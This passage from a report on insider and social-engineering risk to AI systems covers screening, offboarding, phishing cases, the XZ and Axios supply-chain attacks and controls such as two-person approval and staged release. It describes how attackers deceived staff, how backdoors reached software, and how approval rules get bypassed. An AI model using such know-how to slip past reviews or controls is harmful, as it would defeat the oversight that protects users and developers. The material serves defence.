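| How the employer sets the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees wrongly flagged |
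|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To spare most loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the first setting, the test flags 1,606 people, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. The general rule is

chance that a flagged person is a spy = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of spies in the workforce, *s* is the share of spies that the test catches, and *f* is the share of loyal people it wrongly flags. Here *b* is 0.1%, *s* is 80% and *f* is about 16%, which gives 0.5%. Because *b* is so small, wrongly flagged people swamp the result even if the test improves a good deal.

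On the same figures, such a test would do little for the retailer. If one person in a thousand were a traitor, there would be only about a 0.6% chance that any of its six people with full technical access was one. Yet the test would flag about one of the six on average, almost certainly an innocent person. Removing the access that most of the six don't need would reduce the risk more, without accusing anyone.

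Screening can still be useful. If an intelligence service has a reason to target a particular developer, the share of hostile applicants may be well above one in a thousand, and careful checks may also discourage some of them from applying. But passing those checks should never be enough to let someone change a system alone.

### How trusted employees turn

Screening at hiring also cannot reveal a grievance that starts years later. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders began to do harm only after they had joined. Deliberate infiltration is less common. This comparison may be slightly misleading, because trained infiltrators are probably harder to catch and so less likely to be among the known cases.

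The best-known account of how employees come to betray their organisation is the "critical path", which Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. It has four elements. A person has some predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or difficulty getting on with others, and then comes under stress, perhaps from debt, divorce or a lost promotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues. Finally, the organisation responds badly, by ignoring the behaviour or punishing it in a way that makes the person angrier.

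A hypothetical engineer at an AI company loses the leadership of a project. He begins to quarrel with his team and twice skips a required code review. His manager dislikes confrontation and does nothing for two months, then criticises him in front of everyone. A week later, the engineer alters a grader used in the model's training. A private conversation after the first skipped review, or a temporary move to other work, might have prevented this.

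Shaw and Sellers drew the account from known cases of people who did serious harm, so it gives little idea of how many others went through the same troubles and harmed no one. There must be a great many such people, so using the account to identify traitors would produce many false suspects, as the polygraph does. It is more useful for judging when an employee may need help, since offering help does little harm if the employee was never a danger.

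The ByteDance rumour about a quarrel over computing resources would fit this pattern if it were true. Such disputes are common wherever researchers compete for chips. A clear way to appeal against a decision takes little effort to provide and is worth having for reasons unrelated to security.

Practical support can also remove some of an outsider's leverage. An employee with debts is easier to bribe, and one with relatives abroad may face threats against those relatives. Both need someone they can tell about an approach without automatically losing their job, because a person who expects to be dismissed for reporting it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Managers can agree in advance what happens after a report, such as a temporary change of duties on full pay.

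These measures often leave out the people who rate a model's answers. Martin and Mercer observe that these raters tend to be poorly paid gig workers, and that companies know little about their values. Vetting thousands of short-term raters thoroughly is unrealistic. A developer can reduce the risk more by paying them properly and limiting how many training examples each one supplies.

Martin and Mercer's third part, the foundations, determines whether the other measures work in practice. If managers treat a request for a second opinion as an insult, staff will stop asking for one. Somebody also has to be responsible for connecting what different teams know. Human resources may know that an engineer is in difficulty, and the security team may know that he can overwrite a model, without anyone knowing both. Giving one named person access to both kinds of information, under strict confidentiality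 rules, may achieve more than another round of background checks.

### When someone leaves or changes jobs

Martin and Mercer note that some insiders keep doing harm after they leave, because they still have access or remember how things work. Access also builds up when people change roles within an organisation and keep their old permissions, so a transfer needs as much care as a resignation.

For someone who could change an AI system, the usual return of the badge and laptop isn't enough. On or before the last day, the organisation should do the following:

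- Close the person's accounts at the company and at its suppliers, including the one that hosts the model.
- Change every shared password and access key that the person could read. At the retailer, this includes the password of the account that publishes updates.
- Find any scheduled jobs, automated agents or training runs that the person set up, and give each a new owner.
- Have a colleague review the person's recent changes to prompts, training data, graders and permissions.
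- Tell the teams and suppliers who dealt with the person, so that nobody acts on a later request out of habit.

When to withdraw a departing employee's access depends on the circumstances. If a company is dismissing someone who can alter a live system alone, it should withdraw that access when it tells them. Doing the same to everyone who resigns amicably would insult people who have done nothing wrong, and could teach others to hide their plans to leave. Someone who resigns amicably can usually keep working through the notice period, with a colleague approving each change.

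Departure checks come too late to stop a patient insider. Ding did most of his copying months before he resigned from Google. The review of recent changes has the same weakness, since it would not cover a dataset that an engineer altered a year earlier. The review should go back at least to the last version of the system that the organisation has good reason to trust.

### What vetting costs

Thorough vetting means asking about debts, health, relatives and friends. An employer that collects the answers then has to protect them, because an intelligence service could use them to choose which employees to pressure. Martin and Mercer suggest that AI could strengthen screening by searching large amounts of public data about an applicant. It could also produce more false matches, and an applicant who is never told why a job offer was withdrawn can't correct a mistake.

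Heavy suspicion can damage morale as well. Martin and Mercer argue that high trust benefits an organisation well beyond any reduction in insider risk. A company that treats its staff as suspects may lose people who have other offers, and it may create some of the grievances it fears. This is a reason to first reduce the number of roles in which one person could do great damage, and then reserve intrusive checks for the few that remain.

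Suspecting people because of their nationality is the most tempting shortcut and probably the least fair. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, after critics said that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin. Alfozan's lawyer has urged people not to draw conclusions from his being Saudi. Alfozan had talked on a podcast about one day returning home to work, an ordinary ambition for someone who has moved abroad. Suspicion can also make ordinary things look sinister. Prosecutors mentioned several electronic devices in his home, which his lawyers said measured heat and water use and monitored the cat's litter box.

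A rule against foreign staff would exclude many of an AI developer's best researchers, and would still miss domestic employees with a grievance or a debt. A fairer policy asks everyone with the same access the same questions. The company can ask about paid outside roles, investments, job offers and approaches from any government, and repeat the questions each year. Alfozan's online profile listed him as a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. An employer should want to know about such a role whatever the employee's nationality.

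## Closing the routes by which outsiders deceive staff

Vetting cannot predict whether an honest employee will be deceived by an outsider. An outsider who wants to use an employee's access usually gathers facts about the organisation, adopts a believable role, makes a request, and then uses the access gained. The organisation can interrupt the attempt at any of these stages, but safeguards at the later stages are generally more reliable because they can work even when nobody notices the deception.

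### The Twitter takeover of July 2020

On 15 July 2020, scammers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others, and used them to ask the public for bitcoin. They also hijacked the accounts of several cryptocurrency firms regulated by the New York State Department of Financial Services, which investigated and published its findings that October.

SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* reports the regulator's finding that the scammers had apparently first researched Twitter employees' titles and functions to impersonate the IT department better. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, they phoned several employees on the afternoon of 14 July, claimed to be from the help desk and offered to fix a reported problem with the VPN, the secure connection that staff used to work from home.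 The offer was easy to believe because Twitter had moved to remote work in March and its VPN often gave trouble.

The callers then directed employees to a website that looked identical to Twitter's login page. Four employees gave up their details. The callers entered the stolen details at the real site (Cooley, 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*), which prompted the employees to confirm the login, and some did.

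According to Twitter (2020), some of the first employees the attackers deceived did not have access to the tools for managing customer accounts, so the attackers used those employees' logins to study Twitter's internal processes and choose further targets. Once they had the logins of employees with access to the tools, they targeted 130 accounts. They posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. The scam brought in more than $118,000. The alleged leader was a 17-year-old who had just left high school, so such an attack does not require a state's resources.

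| Stage | What the attackers did at Twitter | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Researched job titles, then read internal information through the first stolen logins | Let ordinary logins see as little as possible about who holds powerful access |
| Adopting a role | Posed as the help desk | End the call and ring the help desk on its published internal number |
| Making a request | Sent employees to a copy of the login page | Use security keys, which do not work on a copied page |
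| Using the access | Reset passwords and posted in other people's names | Give few people powerful tools, and require a second person's approval |

The safeguard at the first stage is the weakest because anyone can find job titles on a professional networking site, but it would still have made the second round of research harder.

Twitter said that it strictly limited access to its account tools, but the regulator found its access controls inadequate and noted that the company had gone seven months without a chief information security officer. After the attack, Twitter sharply cut access to the tools and accepted slower customer support as a result. Some of that cut was an emergency measure, but it suggests that Twitter could have managed while giving fewer people access.

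The attackers could see private data and change what the public read. They had no AI model to alter, but chatbots now post on the same network. Someone who took over a chatbot's account could publish false statements in its name without altering the model.

### Messages to staff, and what training achieves

A suspected China-based group tried the same approach in writing on OpenAI's employees, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). The group emailed some employees at their work and personal addresses, posing as ChatGPT users who needed support, and attached a file that would have installed malware. OpenAI heard about the campaign in May 2024 from a source it considered credible, and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of employees' corporate accounts. The public disclosure on 9 October renewed fears about Chinese theft of American AI secrets, according to *OpenAI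 says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024).

The malware could run commands on an infected computer, take screenshots and copy data. If it had reached someone who could edit a system prompt or a training set, the attackers might have been able to alter a model as well as steal information. OpenAI did not say what access the targeted employees had.

OpenAI's email controls worked without requiring any employee to spot the deception. Many companies also rely on "embedded" training, which sends staff a fake phishing email and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation had randomly divided them into five groups. Four groups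 got different kinds of lesson after a click, while the fifth, the control group, saw only an error page.

Trained employees had an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. The least convincing email caught 1.8% of recipients and the most convincing caught 30.8%. In a company of 1,000 people, training would therefore prevent about 17 clicks on a typical email, while a more convincing email could add as many as 290. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the end of the study.

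The compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

Few people paid much attention to the lessons that followed a click. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that this may be because people who finish lessons are more careful to begin with.

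Other field studies are also mostly discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, 801 people who had been offered training clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 who had not. A later experiment by Lain, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training did help, but because it periodically reminded employees of the threat, not because of the lesson itself, which they rarely read. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a more hopeful result from a field experiment with 355 people at a university, in which mindfulness-based training reduced susceptibility more than teaching rules did.

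Cooley concludes from the Twitter case that regular training is critical. The San Diego results make that hard to accept for training as companies usually deliver it. But they cover only hospital staff and emails, so they do not show how AI engineers would respond or whether training helps against phone calls. A brief reminder takes little time and is probably worth keeping. It should also include instructions for reporting a suspicious message, because a single early report lets the security team remove the message from everyone else's inbox.

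### Why one person's mistake must not be enough

Suppose 50 people can change an AI system, and a deception has a 2% chance of working on each of them. The chance that all 50 resist is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is deceived is about 64%. The same calculation gives the chance of finding a poisoned document in a random sample, and the table applies it to groups of other sizes.

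| Chance for each person | 6 people | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 22% | 92% |
| 2% | 11% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but a story that convinces one person is likely to convince others, and one person's warning may protect the rest. The figures are still a useful guide to what an organisation should try to change.

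Training as effective as San Diego's would barely help. If it reduced each person's chance of giving in from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of 50 people gave in would fall from 99.5% to 98.7%. Cutting the number of people with access from 50 to six would help much more. Requiring a second person's approval would also help more. With the original 2% chance of giving in per person, it would reduce the overall chance from 64% to about 2%, if the second person also had an independent 2% chance of giving in.

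The same arithmetic can also help the defenders. If each of 50 recipients has a 10% chance of reporting a suspicious message, someone will almost certainly report it. The report has to arrive before another recipient acts on the message, so reporting should take one click and should never get the employee who reports it into trouble, even if they have already opened the attachment.

### What security keys can and cannot stop

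A security key is a small device, or a chip built into a phone or laptop, that proves who is logging in. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a secret that works only for that site's address. At each login, the site sends a new random number, and the key uses the secret to sign it. A copied login page has a different address, so the key gives the attacker nothing that would work on the real site. A six-digit code is much weaker, because an employee can type it into the copied page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

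Cybersecurity Dive reports that after the 2020 attack, Twitter moved all its employees to security keys in less than three months. Google had made them compulsory in 2017 and, according to 9to5Mac, reported no confirmed account takeovers among its staff a year later. In a comparison Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attacks on users' accounts, while security keys stopped all of them. These results are easier to trust than most vendors' claims because the protection follows from how the keys work, although Google sells security keys and its staff figures had no control group.

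Keys protect little beyond the login itself. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron exploited a flaw in the software that ran OpenAI's community forum and obtained tokens that keep people logged in, including some belonging to OpenAI employees. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, where the researchers could read a private code repository and suggest changes to it. The researchers had deceived nobody, and a key would not have stopped them because the employees had already logged in.

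The researchers suggested a harmless edit to a documentation file, but it was not accepted. People familiar with the repository told reporters that it probably did not contain model weights. As far as is known, the researchers could therefore read code and propose changes, but could not alter a model by themselves.

A key also cannot stop an employee such as Dana, the retailer's contractor, from editing the system prompt herself at a stranger's request.

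### The help desk and call-back rules

Every organisation needs a way to restore access for people who lose a key or forget a password. The help desk that does this is an attractive target because its job is to let in people who cannot prove who they are in the usual way. Clorox, the American bleach maker, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that help-desk staff at its contractor Cognizant gave a caller passwords in 2023 without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant denied responsibility for the breach, saying Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage security.

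A call-back rule requires staff to verify a request through contact details that the organisation already holds. If someone claiming to be Dana asks the retailer's help desk to reset her login, the rule might work like this:

- The help-desk worker writes down the request and ends the call without changing anything.
- The worker rings Dana on the number in the company's records and ignores any number the caller gave.
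- If that number has changed in the past month, the worker checks with Dana's manager instead, because an impostor may have changed it.
- The system alerts Dana's existing devices and waits an hour before the new login can edit the prompt.

The retailer needs to do all this only for the eight people who can edit its system prompt. If each of them needed two resets a year and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take four hours a year in total.

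Employees should use the same method when someone calls them. A Twitter employee who hung up and rang the real help desk would have learned that it had not called. The help desk must answer quickly, because an employee who has to wait 40 minutes to check a two-minute request will soon stop checking. Executives must follow the rule too, since an impostor can easily claim to be one. Help-desk workers need to know that refusing a real executive will not harm their careers.

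Incidents like these support the use of call-backs, but no controlled trial has tested the method, as one did for phishing training in San Diego. The reasoning behind call-backs is still fairly strong, because the employee doesn't have to judge whether the caller sounds honest. A call-back can fail if the attacker controls the phone number on file, or if the colleague who answers also believes the attacker's story.

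### Contractors, vendors and job applicants

A company's own safeguards do not protect data held by a supplier whose staff can be deceived. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had exported data from Mixpanel, a firm that analysed the use of OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel linked the breach to phishing by text message. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some people who used OpenAI's developer platform, but no passwords or conversations. These details gave the attacker no access to the models, but they could help someone write a more convincing message to those customers. Data stolen from one firm can therefore help an attacker prepare an attack on another.

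The right safeguards depend on what each supplier can do. An analytics firm needs only limited data, so a customer can protect itself mostly by sending less. A firm that rates answers or hosts a model can influence the system's behaviour, so its staff should use security keys and follow the same call-back rule as the customer's own employees. The contract should require this and name a person on each side who can confirm unusual requests. When the stranger claims to work for the model's supplier, Dana can call the supplier's named person before editing anything.

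Outsiders can exploit hiring even without getting a job under a false name. Recruiters routinely open files from people they have never met, so they should do it on computers that cannot reach the company's models or prompts. Attackers can also pose as recruiters. The group that targeted OpenAI had asked ChatGPT for variations of a job recruitment message, though OpenAI does not say whom the group meant to send it to. An engineer who is quietly looking for another job is unlikely to ask a manager whether an offer looks genuine. Companies can reduce this risk by telling staff never to open a recruiter's files or coding exercises on a work computer, and by letting them report a suspicious offer without having to explain why they were interested.

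### Volunteers who maintain open-source software

AI companies also depend on software maintained by people they neither employ nor vet. One example is XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows how someone calling themselves Jia Tan took advantage of this over more than two years.

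- October 2021: Jia Tan sent a first, harmless improvement to the code. Other useful contributions followed.
- April to June 2022: two other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems, and one of the accounts used this as a reason for him to hand over part of the work.
- December 2022: Jia Tan had begun adding code directly to the project.
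- February 2024: Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor and released a version that contained it.
- March 2024: the software developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor, 34 days after Jia Tan had added it.

The accounts that pressed Collin were probably fakes, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. The Intercept (2024) reports that once Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, they could contribute without anyone's approval.

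The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in. If that server had stored a model's weights or system prompt, the attacker could have altered them. By the time Freund found the backdoor, the compromised version had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux. There is no public evidence that anyone used the backdoor against an AI company.

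A call-back rule could not have exposed Jia Tan, because nobody knew a real person to call. Jia Tan's years of good work were also real evidence of competence, which is how open-source projects normally judge contributors. Paid help from a company that relied on Collin's software would have been more useful, because he would not have needed to trust the first volunteer who offered. Another partial safeguard is to build software from the public source code instead of a package that the maintainer has prepared. Part of the XZ attack was only in the prepared package, and Arch Linux switched to building from the public source code after the discovery.

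A faster attack in March 2026 reached OpenAI. It targeted the lead maintainer of Axios, a package that many programs use to send requests over the web. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing workspace on the messaging service Slack, with fake profiles of the company's team. They then arranged a video meeting, during which he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed what he took to be the missing part, but it was malware that gave them control of his computer and access to the account he used to publish Axios.

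The attackers published the first altered version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another member of the project then contacted npm, the service that distributes the package, and npm removed the altered versions at 03:15. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

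In those three hours, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the altered package. SecurityWeek quotes OpenAI as saying that the process had access to the certificate that identifies its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, as genuine. A thief with that certificate might have been able to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI's and use it to show people altered answers. The certificate itself gave no access to the model. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or accessed user data. OpenAI still replaced its certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

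Datadog Security Labs (2026) recommends a "dependency cooldown", a waiting period before installing new versions of outside packages. Waiting one day would have protected OpenAI from the altered Axios, while avoiding the altered XZ would have required a wait of about five weeks. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to install those sooner, after someone has checked them.

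Datadog also mentions a separate campaign that month against several software tools, including LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to language models. A malicious version of such a tool might change a prompt or an answer on the way without altering the model. A deployer should therefore include such tools in its inventory, although Datadog does not say that this campaign began by deceiving anyone.

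### How AI changes the odds

AI can help with each stage of a deception, though the evidence is stronger for some stages than others. The group that wrote to OpenAI's staff asked ChatGPT what themes would interest government employees and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that its models had given the group no new capability, though it was assessing its own product.

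An experiment from the same year found a larger effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. When AI researched the recipients and wrote them personal messages, 54% clicked. Messages by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails got 12%. The study was small and its volunteers were not employees at work, so the 54% is not directly comparable with the San Diego rates. The comparison between AI and the human experts is more informative, because it suggests that personal messages no longer need much human labour.

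When messages take less time to prepare, an attacker who once had time to research six people may now be able to approach 500. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success rises from 11% to almost certainty. Better wording might also raise the 2%. A defender can do little about the number of attempts or the chance that each one works, which is another reason to limit what a single success can achieve.

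Voices have also become poor evidence of identity. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Video offers only limited reassurance. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The Axios attackers also copied a real founder's likeness, though the maintainer does not say whether they used AI. A call-back still works in these cases because it depends on who answers a known number, not on how the first caller looked or sounded.

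Persuasion is harder to assess. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations measure what people do as well as what they say they believe. But donating breaks no rule, while an employee who resets a login for a stranger usually has to break one, and can ask a colleague first.

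Workplace deceptions also often involve little argument. The callers who deceived Twitter's staff needed only a believable role and a familiar technical problem. Greater persuasiveness may matter more when an attacker has to build trust slowly or overcome repeated doubts, as in the XZ case, where Jia Tan and the accounts that supported them had to keep up a correspondence for years. AI could make it much easier to do the same with dozens of maintainers at once, and tired volunteers would have good reason to welcome offers of help.

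## Making sure no one can change the system alone

Some deceptions will succeed, and some disloyal employees will pass every check. An organisation therefore needs to set up its systems so that no one can change their behaviour alone. It can adopt five safeguards, roughly in this order: cut the number of people with access, make the remaining access expire, require a second person's approval, have someone other than the author release each change, and release changes in stages. The order matters because requiring a second reviewer for prompt edits achieves little while people can still edit the prompt directly in its database.

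### Fewer people with access

The easiest step is to withdraw permissions that nobody uses. An organisation can compare a list of who is able to change each part of the system with logs of who did so in, say, the past three months. Anyone who could have made a change but didn't is a candidate to lose that permission. Many of these people only need to read a prompt or a dataset, and they can keep read access.

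The retailer in the earlier example can move its publishing account's password into a store that the program can use but no person can read. The outside agency's two employees would then no longer be able to change the system prompt on their own. If two of the four platform engineers also give up their editing rights, the number of people who can change it on their own falls from eight to four.

Limiting access can delay repairs. If only two engineers still have access and both are asleep or on holiday, nobody can fix a fault, so most organisations will want a third person as cover. Experts disagree about how far a large developer should cut access. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 security and AI specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights*. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary,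 infeasible or unjustified.

This safeguard usually fails slowly, as old permissions build up again or an administrator grants a right to a whole team because that is quicker than naming individuals. A monthly count of the people who can change the system alone, rather than of teams or roles, will show if the number is rising again.

### Access that expires

Under "just-in-time" access, nobody holds a permanent right to edit. An engineer who needs to change a setting requests access and gives a reason, then receives access for perhaps two hours before it expires automatically. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research know-how, includes this measure (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

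If an engineer's editing rights are switched on only for the two hours a week they are needed, someone who steals the engineer's login at a random moment has about a 1% chance (2 ÷ 168) of finding them active. A thief who knows the procedure can still request access, and so can a malicious engineer. Expiry therefore works well against forgotten permissions and hurried attackers, but it does little against a patient insider unless someone else has to approve the request.

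Each request might take five minutes, or an hour a week in total for four engineers who each make three requests a week. That is tolerable if approval arrives quickly. If it doesn't, people will ask for access for longer than they need. Signs of failure are easy to find in the records: grants that last weeks, renewals without a gap, and reasons such as "work" that would justify any request.

### Two-person approval

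Two-person approval means a change takes effect only if a second authorised person agrees to it. What that person can usefully check depends on what is changing.

For a system prompt, the reviewer compares the old wording with the new and tests the new version with a few questions. The prompt should be stored in a system that keeps every version, and the live system should accept only an approved version.

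Training data is harder to review because nobody can read 100,000 examples before approving them, and the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed that harmful examples can look harmless. The reviewer can read a random sample, but should also check who supplied the data, which program produced or filtered it, and whether either has changed since the last dataset. The system should then record a fingerprint of the approved files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them) and block training on anything else.

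The second person to approve a file of weights cannot judge it by reading it. They can only confirm that it came from an approved training run, that its fingerprint matches the one recorded when the run ended, and that it passed its tests. The approval is therefore only as reliable as those records. If the engineer who made the file can also edit the records, the reviewer is checking the engineer's own account.

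Reviewing takes little time for a small deployer. Five prompt edits a week, at ten minutes each, would take the retailer's reviewer less than an hour. The wait is usually the bigger problem, since a busy reviewer may not look at an edit until the afternoon. So that a bad change can be undone quickly, one person should be able to restore the last approved version without asking anyone, because a colleague has already agreed to it. This exception should not cover every old version, since xAI blamed outdated instructions for Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

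An approval rule can exist on paper and still not stop anyone, as xAI found when someone circumvented its review of prompt changes.

| How the rule fails | How the failure shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves without reading | Long changes approved within seconds; a reviewer who has never refused one | Smaller changes; occasional planted errors |
| The author chooses a friend, or uses a second account | The same two names on each other's changes | The system assigns the reviewer |
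| Someone edits the change after approval | The live version differs from the approved one | Any later edit cancels the approval |
| Someone uses emergency access to avoid the wait | Emergency logins on quiet days | An immediate alert to colleagues, and a review the next working day |
| An administrator switches off the rule | A change with no approval record; a gap in the log | Two-person approval for the rule itself, with alerts to another team |

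The administrator's power to suspend the rule is probably the most serious of these weaknesses, because it lets one person bypass every other protection. RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass approval of security-relevant code, whether through commands that force a change through or through direct access to the underlying files. An organisation can easily test whether the two-person rule applies to an administrator by asking them to try to make a harmless change alone.

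### How much a reviewer is worth

Suppose that 200 people can each change a system alone and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing harm in a given year. The figures are invented, but they show how the safeguards compare. The chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *p* × *m*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people, *p* is each person's yearly chance of attempting harm, and *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses a harmful change. Without a reviewer, *m* is 1.

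| Arrangement | People | Harmful changes the reviewer misses | Yearly chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 200 | All | 18% |
| Fewer people | 20 | All | 2% |
| Careful reviewer | 200 | One in ten | 2% |
| Careless reviewer | 200 | Half | 9.5% |
| Fewer people and careful reviewer | 20 | One in ten | 0.2% |

Cutting the number of people who can change the system to a tenth has the same effect as adding a reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful changes. If an organisation can make only one of these improvements, cutting access is the safer choice, because the organisation can count the people with access in its permission settings but has to guess how good its reviewers are.

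A security team can roughly estimate how often reviewers miss bad edits by planting some in the review queue. If the team plants 20 over a year and reviewers miss two, the observed miss rate is 10%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. That range applies only to errors like the planted ones, and an insider who knows the reviewers will choose something harder to spot.

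The calculation also assumes that people act independently of each other, that reviewers are equally careful whoever wrote the change, and that each insider tries only once. The last assumption understates the risk, because an author whose refused change looks like an honest mistake can try again. A reviewer who misses one bad change in ten will pass at least one of three attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If a refused change looks odd, it should therefore lead to a conversation with the author as well as a corrected draft.

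Collusion undermines the reviewer much more directly. Suppose the reviewer goes along with the author in one case out of five, out of friendship, for money or because the same outsider has deceived them both. The reviewer then lets through that 20% of harmful changes and misses a tenth of the remaining 80%, so 28% get through in all. With 200 people, the yearly chance of an incident rises from 2% to about 5.4%.

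Reducing the group also makes collusion less likely. Among 200 people, there is a 1.7% chance that two or more turn harmful in the same year. Among 20 people, it is about 0.02%. These figures assume that people turn harmful independently, so they don't account for an employee who recruits a colleague. Having the system pick a reviewer at random, preferably from another team, makes such recruitment harder.

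### Separating the author from the releaser

An author could get one version of a prompt approved and then publish another. To prevent this, the organisation ensures that nobody who can edit a prompt can also release it. The person releasing the prompt only confirms that it is the version the reviewer approved, which a program can do by comparing the fingerprints of the two versions. The people who train a new model should not choose its tests, set the pass mark or approve its release.

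The handover adds perhaps an hour to a prompt edit and a day to a model release. Staffing is a harder problem for small organisations, which may not have enough people. At the retailer, Dana could write the prompt, the product manager could review it and one of the engineers could release it. When one of them is on leave, somebody will be tempted to do two jobs, so it is better to name a substitute in advance.

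Automation can let one person both write and release a change without anyone noticing. If a program publishes every approved change, anyone who can edit that program can release changes, whatever their job title. Searching the logs for changes with the same author and releaser will catch the simple cases. To catch the others, the organisation has to compare the list of authors with the list of people who can edit the publishing program or read its password.

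Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest mandatory holidays and rotation of duties at their fourth level of protection. Banks have long used the same idea against fraud. An employee who must personally keep a concealed change working, or explain away its effects, may be unable to do so while a colleague covers the job for two weeks. Holidays are less useful against a single edit, such as a finished backdoor, that needs no upkeep.

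### Staged release

The last safeguard is a gradual release, which can catch a harmful change that everyone missed. The organisation gives the new version to a small random share of users, compares their conversations with those of users on the old version, and widens the release only if it finds nothing wrong. Someone other than the author of the change should decide when to widen it, using criteria the team wrote down beforehand.

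The right share depends on traffic. A chatbot that sends 2,000,000 replies an hour sends 20,000 of them to 1% of its users. The retailer's assistant sends 3,000 replies an hour, so a 1% release would cover only 30 an hour, and a false returns policy that affects 2% of replies would appear about once every 100 minutes. The retailer would do better to start with 10% and have a person read some of the replies, because complaints alone would probably arrive too late.

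A staged release can delay a change by a day to several weeks. This creates pressure to skip the stages for urgent repairs, and an insider can describe almost any change as urgent. A separate process for emergencies is reasonable, but wherever possible it should restore a known earlier version rather than deploy new text or new weights.

Staged release works badly against behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. If nobody in the first group meets the condition, the comparison will show no difference however long it runs. Staging also fails when a company looks at the wrong measure, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update that its trial users liked. An organisation can tell that its early stages are not testing much if users usually discovered past faults after the full release.

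### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels that can be used to judge how far a developer has gone with such measures. Each level is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker, and the report lists the protections that its authors and the experts they consulted thought necessary for it. A developer is supposed to have all the protections from the lower levels before claiming a higher one.

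| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only necessary access, with a log of it |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals and groups making moderate or untargeted attempts | Regular removal of unneeded permissions, and records of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Limits on numbers, no permanent access, two approvals for sensitive code, and screening every six months |
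| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | A 24-hour wait for some code changes, logs that nobody can edit, and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Supervision of everyone who physically enters |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one here because RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A supplier that describes its security as SL2 is therefore not claiming that it can stop a determined employee.

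At SL3, RAND recommends that no more than 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, no more than 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 be able to make copies. Outside testers should also receive an employee's login and try to do damage with it, which tests insider defences much better than an attack from the internet.

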